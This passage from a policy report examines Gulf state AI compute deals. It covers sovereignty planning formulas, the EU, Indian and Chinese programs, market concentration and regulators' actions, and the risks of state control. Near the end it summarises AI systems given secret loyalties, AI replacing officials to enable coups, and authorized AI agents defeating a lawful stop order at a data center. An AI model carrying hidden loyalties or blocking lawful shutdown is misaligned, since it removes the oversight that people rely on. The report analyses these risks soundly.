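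The comparison with oil fails because, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge, foreign oil companies came to the Gulf to buy a scarce resource, whereas AI companies come offering to supply one. Oil also has to be extracted where it lies, but a developer can put chips in Texas or Norway. The 2026 war raised oil prices worldwide, while the damage to Amazon's data centers mostly disrupted customers in the region. Zalayat had described a Gulf strategy of making data centers so important that Washington would have to defend them, as it once defended oil, but the Gulf still has too few for that.

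Chips also lose their usefulness much faster than oil fields do. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI as an instrument of national power, already describes the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, as approaching the end of its life. Saudi Arabia took 47 years to go from granting an oil concession to full ownership, which is about nine five-year generations of chips. An oil field seized in the 1970s could produce for decades, but a government that seized a GPU cluster would have to buy most of it again within a few years, from the country whose companies it had expropriated.

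The land, buildings, power plants and grid connection do last for decades, so the oil precedent is more useful for them. It suggests that Khazna may eventually ask for a share of its tenants' business as well as rent.

### How much dependence to accept

No country can make everything that advanced AI requires, so governments have to choose which dependencies to accept. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, express this choice as a planning problem. They work at the consulting firm Accenture but wrote in a personal capacity. In their model, a country's AI sovereignty is a weighted sum of four capacities, each on a scale from 0 to 1: data (*D*), compute (*C*), control of models (*M*), and norms (*N*), meaning how well AI fits local languages and values. Spending raises each capacity with diminishing returns. For compute,

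*C* = 1 − e^(−*ax*),

where *x* is the money spent and *a* is how efficiently the country turns money into capacity. Control of models gets a bonus of θ*DC*, with θ measuring how much data and compute help each other. If θ is 0.5, a country with plenty of compute (*C* = 0.9) but little usable data (*D* = 0.2) gets a bonus of only 0.09. Raising *D* to 0.6 triples it. The planner should spend on each capacity until the last dollar adds the same amount of sovereignty everywhere.

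The planner also chooses a level of openness, *O*, from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for full use of foreign clouds, models and research. Openness brings benefits of *g* ln(1 + *kO*), which grow more slowly as *O* rises, and a cost of λ*pO*, where *p* is the exposure that each unit of openness adds and λ is how much the country minds the risk. If α is the weight that the country puts on sovereignty, the best level is

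*O*\* = (1 − α)*g* / (λ*p*) − 1/*k*,

or the nearest limit if the result falls outside 0 to 1.

Singh and Sengupta conclude that isolation and full openness are rarely the best choice, but their formula supports this less than they suggest. With the invented values α = 0.7, *g* = 1 and *k* = 4, a risk term λ*p* of 0.5 gives an openness of 0.35. Halving the risk term gives 0.95, and doubling it gives 0.05. Two planners whose risk estimates differed by a factor of two could therefore reach very different policies, and nobody has measured these values.

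A bigger problem is that the model counts all spending on chips as a gain in sovereignty. Humain would raise Saudi Arabia's score by buying Nvidia systems that it can't replace without an American license. A better version would discount each purchase more the longer the country would take to replace it.

Singh and Sengupta assume that Saudi Arabia and the UAE value sovereignty highly and have plenty of money. They cite the assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42 as a way to reduce exposure, but the terms Microsoft has described mainly protect American technology from misuse and do not promise the UAE continued service. Singh and Sengupta's practical advice addresses that gap better, and includes exit terms in cloud contracts and, for India, domestic backups for critical services. They also suggest the Gulf states keep their own GPUs more than 75% busy, since idle chips add to a country's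 costs without making it more independent.

### National programs outside the Gulf

China, the European Union and India are each trying to build capacity in a different way.

| Program | Scale | Who owns the chips | Foreign inputs | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's domestic chips and data centers | About 1 million H100-equivalents in the whole country at the end of 2025 | Technology companies, state telecom operators, cities | Nvidia chips, chipmaking machines, memory | Washington reviews some chip sales case by case and has restricted rental abroad |
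| EU gigafactories | Up to seven sites with at least 100,000 chips each | Private consortia | American chips, possibly American anchor customers | No bids by October, deadline moved to December 3 |
| India's subsidized access | More than 38,000 GPUs | 14 or 15 companies, mostly private | American chips | Weak demand, 10,000 more GPUs planned |

The European Commission opened bidding for its "gigafactories" in July 2026. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that the seven sites would more than double the EU's AI compute. Public funds would provide about €10 billion and private investors €20 billion. This €30 billion total looks too small for sites of the stated size. Epoch estimates that 100,000 Blackwell chips and their buildings cost $7.6 billion (about €6.7 billion), which comes to about €47 billion for seven sites.

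The private partners will also have to pay for construction before the public money arrives. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU will buy computing time once a site is running. The EU's purchases are capped at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match them. Only €1 billion of EU money is committed so far, and another €4 billion depends on the budget after 2027.

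The tender allows American hyperscalers to fill the rest of each site as anchor customers, and the services they run there may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions. Europe could end up as a landlord for American companies, as Abu Dhabi is, but with more of its own law applying to the site. The Commission extended the deadline to December 3 after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Some bidders were still preparing theirs. In mid-November the Catalan government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square meters of land for a site at Móra la Nova, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026).

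India started smaller and already has working machines. Private companies such as Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta buy the GPUs, and the government subsidizes their use by startups and researchers. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) gives a subsidized price of about 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour. Some of the 38,000 GPUs are weaker than H100s, but even if all of them were H100s, they would equal less than half of Humain's 2025 allowance.

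India's problem so far is too little demand for computing. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (ANI, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for 9.3 million GPU hours, enough to keep 38,000 GPUs busy for about ten days. The figure may leave out some uses, but officials also say that demand is too low. *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (Business Standard, 2026) reported in October that the government would encourage the GPUs' owners to sell computing to customers abroad.

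The government plans to buy five years of computing time in advance on the next 10,000 GPUs. An official gave 57 and 168 rupees an hour as example prices. At the lower price, the purchase would cost about a quarter of the mission's original budget. At the higher price, it would cost about 74 billion rupees, or 70% of that budget. In both cases, the government would take on the risk that the chips become outdated. Sahdev argues that India should spend more on data in its own languages, because competition will make computing cheaper without its help. The low use of the existing GPUs supports that argument.

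China is the only one of the three with a serious domestic supply of AI chips, mainly from Huawei. It still depends on Nvidia chips, foreign chipmaking machines and imported memory. Ownership is spread among private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, state-owned telecom operators, and a network of city-owned data centers that the Ada Lovelace Institute lists as an example of public computing. TIME reported that in the 2024 census, China had more cloud regions with GPUs than the United States, but none that offered H100s.

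### Do Chinese state-owned firms have more compute than Gulf firms?

As a group, Chinese state-owned firms almost certainly had more AI compute running at the end of 2025 than any Gulf firm. Chinese companies owned roughly 1 million H100-equivalents by then. State-owned firms would have needed only 9% of that to match the 89,000 that the US government had just allowed G42 or Humain to buy, and few of those chips had arrived.

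The telecom operators' own figures support this. For the end of 2024, China Telecom reported about 35 exaflops of AI computing, China Mobile about 29 and China Unicom about 17 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second). An H100 does a little under a thousandth of an exaflop in 16-bit arithmetic, so the three operators together had the equivalent of about 82,000 H100s a year before Humain received its first Blackwells.

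It is much less certain whether any single Chinese state-owned firm is ahead of G42. China Telecom's 35 exaflops equal about 35,000 H100s. The 80 megawatts that Core42 had in the United States in 2025 could have powered up to 55,000 H100s, though nobody outside the company knows how many chips it had installed. The operators' figures are also hard to check. They may include partners' machines, and some chipmakers quote a peak speed that is twice what most programs can reach.

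G42 may soon own more compute than any Chinese operator, because the first phase of Stargate UAE alone would add 253,000 H100-equivalents. But OpenAI will decide how most of those chips are used, while the Chinese operators run their own machines and choose whom to rent them to.

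## Judging the effect on competition

The effect of new computing capacity on competition depends on who sets its price and chooses its customers. G42's subsidiary Core42 rents out computing that it runs itself, so customers have one more company to buy from. At Stargate UAE, G42 mainly houses machines for OpenAI, which was already one of the world's largest users of AI compute. That project also adds to G42's capacity, but it doesn't add a supplier.

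### Three markets and their warning signs

The Gulf deals affect the markets for rented AI compute, frontier models and chips. A single deal can increase competition in one market and reduce it in another. For example, a Saudi data center full of Nvidia chips could help a small developer compete with OpenAI while further strengthening Nvidia's position in chips.

| Market | Price | Exclusivity | Switching | Smaller developers |
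|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting AI compute | Cost of a GPU for an hour | Must the customer buy from one cloud? | Time and fees to move data and software | Can they rent without a long contract? |
| Developing frontier models | Price of comparable models | Can only one cloud sell the model? | Can customers swap one model for another? | Can they get thousands of linked chips? |
| Supplying chips | Price for a given computing speed | Must the buyer take one brand? | Cost of rewriting software | Do they get firm delivery dates? |

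The GPU rental market has been tight. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes. Small developers had trouble getting GPUs even before that. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, draws on internal documents from large cloud providers. One provider complained that "scarce GPU resources" were going disproportionately to a few large customers at steep discounts. In 2023, another wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed GPUs in short bursts and couldn't sign long contracts.

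### What smaller developers gain

Cohere is the best example of a smaller developer getting compute from a state-backed firm. Humain is to provide it with at least 50 megawatts. *Cohere lands compute and development deal with Saudi Arabia's AI firm Humain* (Hemmadi, 2026) calls this Cohere's first announced compute deal outside North America. Three weeks earlier, Cohere had secured capacity at a 14-megawatt data center in British Columbia. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN, Cohere to build Arabic AI models* describes the Saudi capacity as dedicated to Cohere, with room to grow over five years.

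Fifty megawatts would run about 60,000 H100-equivalents if Humain uses GB200s. That is plenty for serving business customers, for whom Cohere competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would not put Cohere on their level. Semafor reported that the capacity starts in late 2027. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast for that year is "low double-digit" gigawatts, at least 200 times as much. The companies did not disclose the price, so outsiders cannot tell whether Humain undercut the hyperscalers.

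Luma AI is also gaining 100 megawatts of capacity in Saudi Arabia, and Nebius is gaining up to 50. Nebius could provide some of its capacity to startups, although its customers include Microsoft and Meta.

Core42 is trying to become a supplier in the hyperscalers' own markets. It arranged $550 million of financing with the bank HSBC in February and May 2026 to expand its AI cloud in the United States and Europe, according to Data Centre Solutions' *Core42 raises $550 million to scale global AI infrastructure* (2026). At Epoch's cost per megawatt for Stargate UAE, that would pay for only about 14 megawatts of capacity, including chips. Still, a commercial bank has more reason than a sovereign wealth fund to check that the expansion will attract customers.

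A state-backed supplier may also charge less, because its owner can wait longer for a profit. Aroko, a consultancy, argued in a July 2026 letter to investors that such owners can keep building long after private investors would have stopped. Lower prices would help anyone renting GPUs but hurt a company like CoreWeave, which has to repay its lenders and might cut back or leave the market. If that happened, prices could rise again.

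### What the leaders gain

Most of the announced Gulf capacity with a known customer is for companies that already lead. OpenAI is due to get most of a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, xAI has plans for 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia, and Microsoft is adding 200 megawatts with Khazna. Cohere, Luma and Nebius together have at most about 200 megawatts. If the whole gigawatt is counted as OpenAI's, the three leaders get nearly nine-tenths of the total. The xAI project may never reach its full size, but even if it is left out, OpenAI and Microsoft get six-sevenths of the rest.

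The hyperscalers were strong in the region before these deals. Patel and colleagues wrote that these companies already dominated Saudi data centers and intended to grow. Public contracts can strengthen their position. Semafor reported in July 2026 that the UAE had chosen Microsoft, working with G42, to automate government services.

A reasonable defense of leasing to the leaders is that it frees capacity elsewhere. If OpenAI moves some of its inference to Abu Dhabi, it needs fewer GPUs from Oracle or CoreWeave, and those companies can rent them to someone else. This works if the market lacks buildings and electricity. If it lacks chips, a Blackwell installed in Abu Dhabi is one that another site doesn't get, and total capacity stays the same. Amazon told investors in October 2024 that chips were the main shortage. Power has since become a serious limit too, so the Gulf sites probably relieve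 some of the shortage, though less than their size suggests.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta) together still used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15%. The rest goes to smaller developers, companies running openly available models, systems that recommend posts and products, and work on biology and robotics. Because much of this remaining compute is already in use, a newcomer can't simply rent all of it.

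The leaders' share is also likely to grow. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, against threefold for the world as a whole. Epoch works through a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and grow a third faster than the total. After *t* years their share is

20% × 1.33*ᵗ*,

which doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% in five. Growth would have to slow before then, because the two companies would run out of other people's chips to rent. But the example shows why 50 megawatts for Cohere matters more than its size suggests. In a market that two buyers are absorbing, a smaller developer with a five-year reservation has some protection.

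Rivals also rent compute to each other. In 2026 xAI agreed to let Anthropic use its whole Colossus 1 data center (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price. Developers can evidently get compute even from a competitor, but they need enough money to pay for it.

### Suppliers of chips

The chip market is the most concentrated of the three. Nvidia made about 65% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. State-backed firms have given some of Nvidia's rivals large orders. G42 was the biggest customer of Cerebras, Humain formed a venture with AMD, and Aramco bought Groq's chips. Such orders can keep a young chip company in business while few other customers will risk rewriting their software for its chips.

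However, most of the chips in the licensed and announced Gulf deals are Nvidia's. Nvidia also licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder in December 2025, so the Saudi orders helped build up a rival that Nvidia then largely absorbed. American export policy makes it hard for Gulf firms to buy from Huawei. Washington has security reasons for this policy, but the policy leaves Nvidia with one fewer competitor in the region.

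### Working out the concentration index

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of every company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal companies score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives larger companies more weight. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. A merger that raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800 is presumed to harm competition unless the companies show otherwise.

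Most of the inputs to the calculation come from Epoch AI's ownership estimates. Google owned about 25% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Meta about 10%, and the five hyperscalers together 71%. That leaves 36% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The table divides this 36% using an assumed split, based on Epoch AI's finding that Microsoft and Amazon are among the four largest owners.

| Owner | Share of compute | Share squared |
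|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft (assumed) | 18% | 324 |
| Amazon (assumed) | 11% | 121 |
| Meta | 10% | 100 |
| Oracle (assumed) | 7% | 49 |
| CoreWeave | 4% | 16 |
| xAI | 3% | 9 |
| All others, treated as 22 owners with 1% each | 22% | 22 |
| Total | 100% | 1,266 |

The assumed split doesn't change the overall result much. If Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had 12% each, the total would be about 1,200. If Microsoft had as much as Google and the other two shared the rest, it would be about 1,460.

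Now suppose a state-backed firm gets 8% of the world's compute, which is what the Abu Dhabi campus and Humain would have in 2030 if they built everything they have announced. Everyone else's share shrinks to 92% of what it was. If the firm sells the computing itself, as an independent supplier, the index becomes

0.92² × 1,266 + 8² ≈ 1,136,

a fall of 130 points.

If the firm is only a landlord and Microsoft decides who uses the machines, the 8% belongs with Microsoft's share. That share has shrunk from 18% to 16.6%, so it rises to 24.6%. The index becomes

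1,136 + 2 × 16.6 × 8 ≈ 1,401,

which is 135 points higher than at the start. The same buildings and chips can therefore make the market less concentrated or more concentrated, depending on the contract.

The choice of tenant matters too. If the tenant were Oracle instead of Microsoft, the index would be about 1,239, slightly below where it started, because Oracle is much smaller. If it were OpenAI, which owns almost no chips, OpenAI would appear in the ownership index as a new entrant. That would be misleading because OpenAI is already one of the largest users, and its share would grow in an index based on use.

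An 8% share is also a high estimate, since the most likely share in 2030 is closer to 2%. At 2%, the index would fall by about 46 points with an independent supplier and rise by about 25 with Microsoft as the tenant, and neither change would affect customers much.

How the market is defined affects the concentration index more than the Gulf firms do. Meta owns many chips but rents out few of them, so a startup looking for GPUs has fewer sellers to choose from than the table suggests. In general cloud services worldwide, AWS has 28%, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026). Those three alone add 1,421 points to the index. In the UK, where AWS and Microsoft together have up to 70% of spending, the index could be around 2,500.

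### When one investor owns parts of several rivals

The index treats every company as independent, but some of them share investors, which economists call common ownership. Suppose developer A cuts its prices, earns $60 million more and costs developer B $100 million. An investor who owns 2% of A alone gains $1.2 million, but one who owns 2% of each company loses $0.8 million and would have preferred that A not cut its prices.

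MGX has invested in three competing AI developers. It joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reported that MGX also took part in xAI's last funding round and in Anthropic's $65 billion round of May 2026. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in xAI in December 2024, and Anthropic named it as an investor in a September 2025 round. It is less clear whether Qatar has shares in OpenAI. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI, and its shares have since become shares in SpaceX.

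These stakes are probably small. Anthropic's May round valued the company at $965 billion, so the round's investors together got less than 7%, and MGX was one of many. Hancock reported that SpaceX was about to go public at $1.77 trillion. Even if Humain's $3 billion stake had doubled in value by then, it would be about a third of 1% of the company.

Aroko states that no leading American developer has given a state investor a board seat or special control rights. The claim is plausible, but it comes from an investment letter, and the shareholder agreements that would settle it are not public. Investors in private companies often have the right to see financial reports, and sometimes the right to invest in later funding rounds. According to the FTC, even Amazon and Google, which had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, reportedly had non-voting shares.

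Votes matter because of how an investor's interests could reach the managers. A standard model assumes that A's managers weigh each shareholder's interests by that shareholder's votes. The weight they then put on a dollar of B's profit, compared with a dollar of their own, is

*w* = Σ *v*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / Σ *v*ᵢ*a*ᵢ,

where *v*ᵢ is investor *i*'s share of the votes in A, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are its shares of the profits of A and B. If 50 investors own 2% of A each and one of them also owns 2% of B, *w* is 0.02. A's managers would care about B's profits only 2% as much as their own. If the common investor had 10% of both companies and 45 others had 2% of A each, *w* would jump to 0.36. If its shares had no votes, *w* would be zero.

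The evidence from other industries is mixed. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, found that overlapping shareholders raised US airfares by 3% to 7%. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) reexamined the airline data and found no such effect. They traced the earlier result to the market-share component of the common ownership measure, not the ownership component. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) found that breakfast cereal prices were more consistent with companies pursuing only their own profits than with companies also acting in the interests of their rivals' shareholders.

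Softer competition is also less likely among AI developers than among airlines, because the investors' money goes to the companies. An investment fund usually buys airline shares from another investor, and the airline gets nothing. MGX bought into funding rounds, and Anthropic said it would spend the money on more compute. For now, the Gulf's investments let the developers spend more on competing with each other. The incentive to compete could change once the developers are profitable and their investors care more about prices than growth.

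Information sharing is a more immediate concern. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX, which has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and G42, which is building capacity for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. G42 can see when OpenAI plans to add capacity there, and Anthropic or xAI would find that useful. FTC staff raised the same problem about cloud providers, which learn about their partners' finances, customers and chip designs while developing competing models. A contract that bars G42 from sharing its tenants' plans with MGX would help if different people ran the two companies.

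American companies have more of these overlaps. Google has invested at least $2.55 billion in Anthropic while competing with it directly. Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime partner, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

### What competition authorities have done

The FTC's 2025 report covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff found that the developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on the investor's cloud. Anthropic, for instance, reportedly committed in 2023 to spend $4 billion with AWS over five years. Humain's investment in xAI is similarly circular because xAI is Humain's prospective tenant.

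FTC staff also described how hard it is to switch cloud providers. OpenAI began its partnership with Microsoft in July 2019 and still seemed to be moving its software to Azure 17 months later. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. That exclusivity has since loosened, and OpenAI has signed cloud deals with Google and Amazon.

The report was a study and contained no finding on whether anyone had broken the law. FTC commissioner Andrew Ferguson partly dissented from it in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) and became the agency's chairman three days later.

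The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated cloud services more generally. It finished on July 31, 2025, and recommended considering Microsoft and AWS for "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules on how they do business, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year, according to TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft*, and the CMA partly blamed egress fees, which customers pay to move their data out. The CMA thought AI had so far had little influence on competition but would matter more later, according to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful” cloud dominance*.

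The CMA's board did not follow the recommendation. On March 31, 2026, it chose to investigate Microsoft's business software but not cloud services, a decision that Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) called a surprise. Microsoft and Amazon had promised changes to egress fees and to how well their clouds work with others. In October the CMA said the two companies could do more, and in November it asked cloud developers for further evidence, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026). It has proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for business software and must decide by February 13, 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

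The European Union has gone furthest. On December 8, 2026, the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest digital platforms. They are the first cloud services to be designated under the law. The Commission began investigating in November 2025 and told both companies its preliminary view in June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026).

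The two companies have six months to comply. Kirkwood explains that they must let customers move their data out continuously and switch between software services on their clouds, and that fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The Commission found that proprietary technology makes leaving difficult and that heavy investment in AI is reinforcing the problem. But few of the law's rules were written with cloud services in mind, and the Commission is still investigating how well it suits them.

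None of these cases concerns a Gulf firm, but the European rules could help one, Core42. It is expanding its cloud in Europe, where American companies have most of the market. A bank in Frankfurt that can copy its data out of Azure at any time can try Core42 with less risk, though it would still have to rewrite any software that depends on Microsoft's own tools.

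## Judging the danger of state control over frontier-scale compute

A deal that makes computing cheaper could still be dangerous if it helps a ruler watch people, fight wars or govern without their consent. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the groups that might misuse powerful AI to gain or keep power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, non-democratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies. Amodei runs Anthropic, in which MGX has invested, so he has an interest in how the last two groups are ranked. He ranks the third group below China because hosting data centers doesn't enable a country to advance the frontier, but he warns that such a government could seize the machines and use the AI running on them.

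The amount of compute a government would need varies enormously from one kind of harm to another.

### What 200 megawatts and 1 gigawatt can do

The table compares the two stages of Stargate UAE with the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used in December 2025. The training figures assume a 90-day run with chips at a fifth of their peak 8-bit speed, or about 400 trillion operations a second for each H100-equivalent. The inference figures assume a large model that needs 200 billion operations per token (a word or part of a word). An H100-equivalent could then produce about 1,000 tokens a second, enough for 20 AI agents working at 50 tokens a second each. Agents that handle long documents use more memory, so the low end of the range is four agents per H100-equivalent.

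| | First 200 MW | Full 1 GW | OpenAI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 253,000 | 2.02 million | 1.74 million |
| Largest 90-day training run, in operations | 8 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| Compared with the training of Grok 4 | 1.6 times | 12 times | 11 times |
| AI agents running at once | 1–5 million | 8–40 million | 7–35 million |
| Chatbot users, at OpenAI's 2025 rate | 290 million | 2.3 billion | 1 billion, with half its compute |

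Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and is the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its research. The first phase could therefore complete a training run of that size in about two months. It would have about two-fifths of the compute xAI used in late 2025 and a fifth of what Anthropic used. It would have been the largest AI data center in the world in the spring of 2025, since Epoch AI estimates that the largest had 200,000 H100-equivalents that February and 300,000 in June.

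Stargate UAE's full gigawatt would provide more compute than the median estimate for any leading developer in December 2025, but Epoch AI doesn't expect it to be complete until January 2028. The compute at the largest single site has been doubling every seven months. If that continues from Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100-equivalents, the largest site will have about 4 million by then, twice as many as Stargate UAE.

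Training runs have been growing even faster, by a factor of about five a year. At that rate, a leading run at the start of 2028 would take nearly 3 × 10²⁸ operations. The full gigawatt would need 13 months to complete it, and the first phase would need almost nine years. If runs grow by a factor of only three a year, the full gigawatt could complete a leading run in about four months. Whether a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi will count as frontier-scale in 2028 depends heavily on how fast training runs grow elsewhere.

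### A state trains its own frontier model

To have an AI that no foreign company could withdraw, a government would have to train its own. It would need chips it controls, good researchers and training data. It would also need to carry out a long series of experiments and a very large final training run, and then have more chips to put the model to use. Stargate UAE would not give the government control of the chips, because OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the machines. In the middle forecast for 2030, G42 and Humain together have 0.6 gigawatts of their own, spread across two countries.

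Even a state with a gigawatt of compute could not use it all for one training run. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training, and Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A state that divided its compute the same way would have less than a quarter left for the final run, enough to train Grok 4 about three times in 90 days.

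Researchers matter as much as chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in training methods. A Gulf firm with fewer experienced researchers could easily have the same problem.

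The Emirati laboratories do have experience building models, however. In 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, which it trained on chips rented from Amazon, using less than a hundredth of the compute that went into Grok 4. In 2025 the city's AI university and G42 released K2 Think, built on an openly available model from Alibaba. A state can avoid most of the cost of training by starting from someone else's model, but it then starts behind the frontier.

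The shortage of researchers may also be temporary. Amodei expects each generation of AI to help design and train the next. If so, a state with access to the best models could use them to do some of the work of the researchers it can't hire.

### A state runs millions of AI agents

Running a finished model is much easier than training one. A government would need a capable model, chips to run it, and access to the messages, cameras or computer networks it wanted AI agents to work on. It would also need police or soldiers to act on what the agents found. Amodei fears surveillance in particular, because AI could read a whole population's communications and identify the disloyal, which no secret police force has ever had enough people to do.

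Mass surveillance at home takes little compute. The UAE has about 11 million residents. If each of them spoke and wrote 20,000 tokens a day, a model would have to read about 2.5 million tokens a second. At the speed assumed in the table, that takes about 2,500 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the first phase of Stargate UAE. G42's first American license, in November 2025, allowed it more than 30 times that many. A smaller model would need fewer than 2,500. Keeping a state below frontier scale therefore does almost nothing to prevent this surveillance.

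An AI developer's refusal to help doesn't prevent mass surveillance either, because openly available models can already sort and summarize conversations. Surveillance is most likely to fail because end-to-end encryption hides messages from the network, or because the model makes too many errors across millions of people. Neither weakness is very reassuring in a country where the state has great influence over the telephone companies and no independent press can expose mistakes. Abu Dhabi and Dubai both already have citywide camera systems.

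Cyber operations used to require scarce specialists. In 2021, three former American intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay $1.7 million to settle US charges that they had provided hacking services to an Emirati company. AI agents could make such people less necessary. Replacing them would also remove a check, because some foreign employees can refuse to continue and others can report what they have seen.

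In cyber operations and war, the opponent's AI matters too. Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI could defend against these uses. A state with 2% of the world's compute would be badly outmatched by the United States or China but could be far ahead of a poor neighbor. The Emirati armed forces have been able to import American AI chips without a license since July 2026, so the government doesn't need to take anything from OpenAI for these uses.

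### A state gets hold of a foreign developer's model

A state could also gain control of a model by hosting it. If the developer installs the model on machines in the host country, someone could obtain a usable copy, and the state could run it on its own chips without the developer's restrictions. A small data center would be enough to run a few thousand agents on that copy, so the size of the original site hardly matters.

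The plan fails if the developer's encryption holds, or if the state's engineers can't make the copy work. A stolen model also becomes outdated quickly when developers release new ones every few months. But a government that only wanted to monitor its own citizens could use an old model for years.

A state can also attempt this without hosting anything. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, which wanted information about its critics' accounts. The same approach could work on an employee at an AI company in San Francisco. Hosting adds to the danger because it makes it easier for the state to reach the machines and put pressure on the people who maintain them.

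The host government might get much of what it wants by becoming a paying customer, as the UAE's government already has for other AI services, or by ordering a company to hand over users' conversations under local law. The developer's main protections are then its contract and its willingness to refuse, but it could lose access to a site worth tens of billions of dollars if it refuses.

### A state threatens to withdraw the compute

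A host needs no technical skill to use leverage. It waits until a tenant or customer depends on its data centers, then makes a demand and hints that it might cut the power or cancel the contract. This threat would be weak against OpenAI if the host controlled 200 megawatts and stronger if it controlled a gigawatt.

Customers in poorer countries would be easier to pressure. The Middle East Institute hopes that Gulf data centers will serve markets across the Middle East, North Africa and South Asia with more than 1.5 billion people. A ministry that ran its tax system or hospitals on those data centers would find it hard to oppose Abu Dhabi in a dispute over a port or a war. A threat to cut off service would fail if the ministry could switch to another cloud in time. The threat would also damage the host's reputation with its other customers, so a government would probably reserve it for important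 disputes.

### A small group rules without officials and soldiers

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and advanced AI could reduce this dependence. In November 2017, Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had many princes and businessmen detained, and the king removed the head of the National Guard on the same day. The crown prince could not safely move against the elite while another prince commanded an armed force.

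Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) analyze the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought. They argue that one person or a very small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy, and they describe three ways that AI makes this easier:

- A head of state or military leader replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader, and no longer needs people who might refuse an illegal order.
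- People who build AI give it a secret loyalty to themselves. Other institutions then test it, find nothing wrong and put it to work, perhaps in weapons.
- A few insiders keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its skill in strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking to gain power before anyone can respond.

These routes need different amounts of compute. Replacing office workers takes mostly inference, and the first phase in Abu Dhabi could run more agents than the UAE government has employees. Soldiers are harder to replace because an AI that guards a building or a border needs physical machines, which someone has to manufacture and maintain. A secret loyalty requires influence over training, though a small group could add it to an existing model without a frontier-scale training run. Exclusive access works only for whoever is ahead of everyone else, and a Gulf state with 2%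 of the world's compute is unlikely to be ahead.

The first route fits a Gulf monarchy best, but the ruler there already has power. AI would mainly make it harder for his subjects or relatives to remove him. The second and third routes fit the leaders of American AI companies and agencies better, because they have the best models. The report analyzes possible routes but does not show how likely any of them is. Its argument also depends on AI being able to do most of the work of an army or government, and on other people failing to notice in time.

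### When authorized AI agents defeat a lawful stop

Control could also fail without any plot. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) consider a data center that AI agents help run. They define compute-sovereignty capture as occurring when the lawful authorities can no longer use a power they had declared essential, such as stopping a computing job by a deadline, and have no independent way to regain it. The authorities may still own the hardware and have the legal right to give the order.

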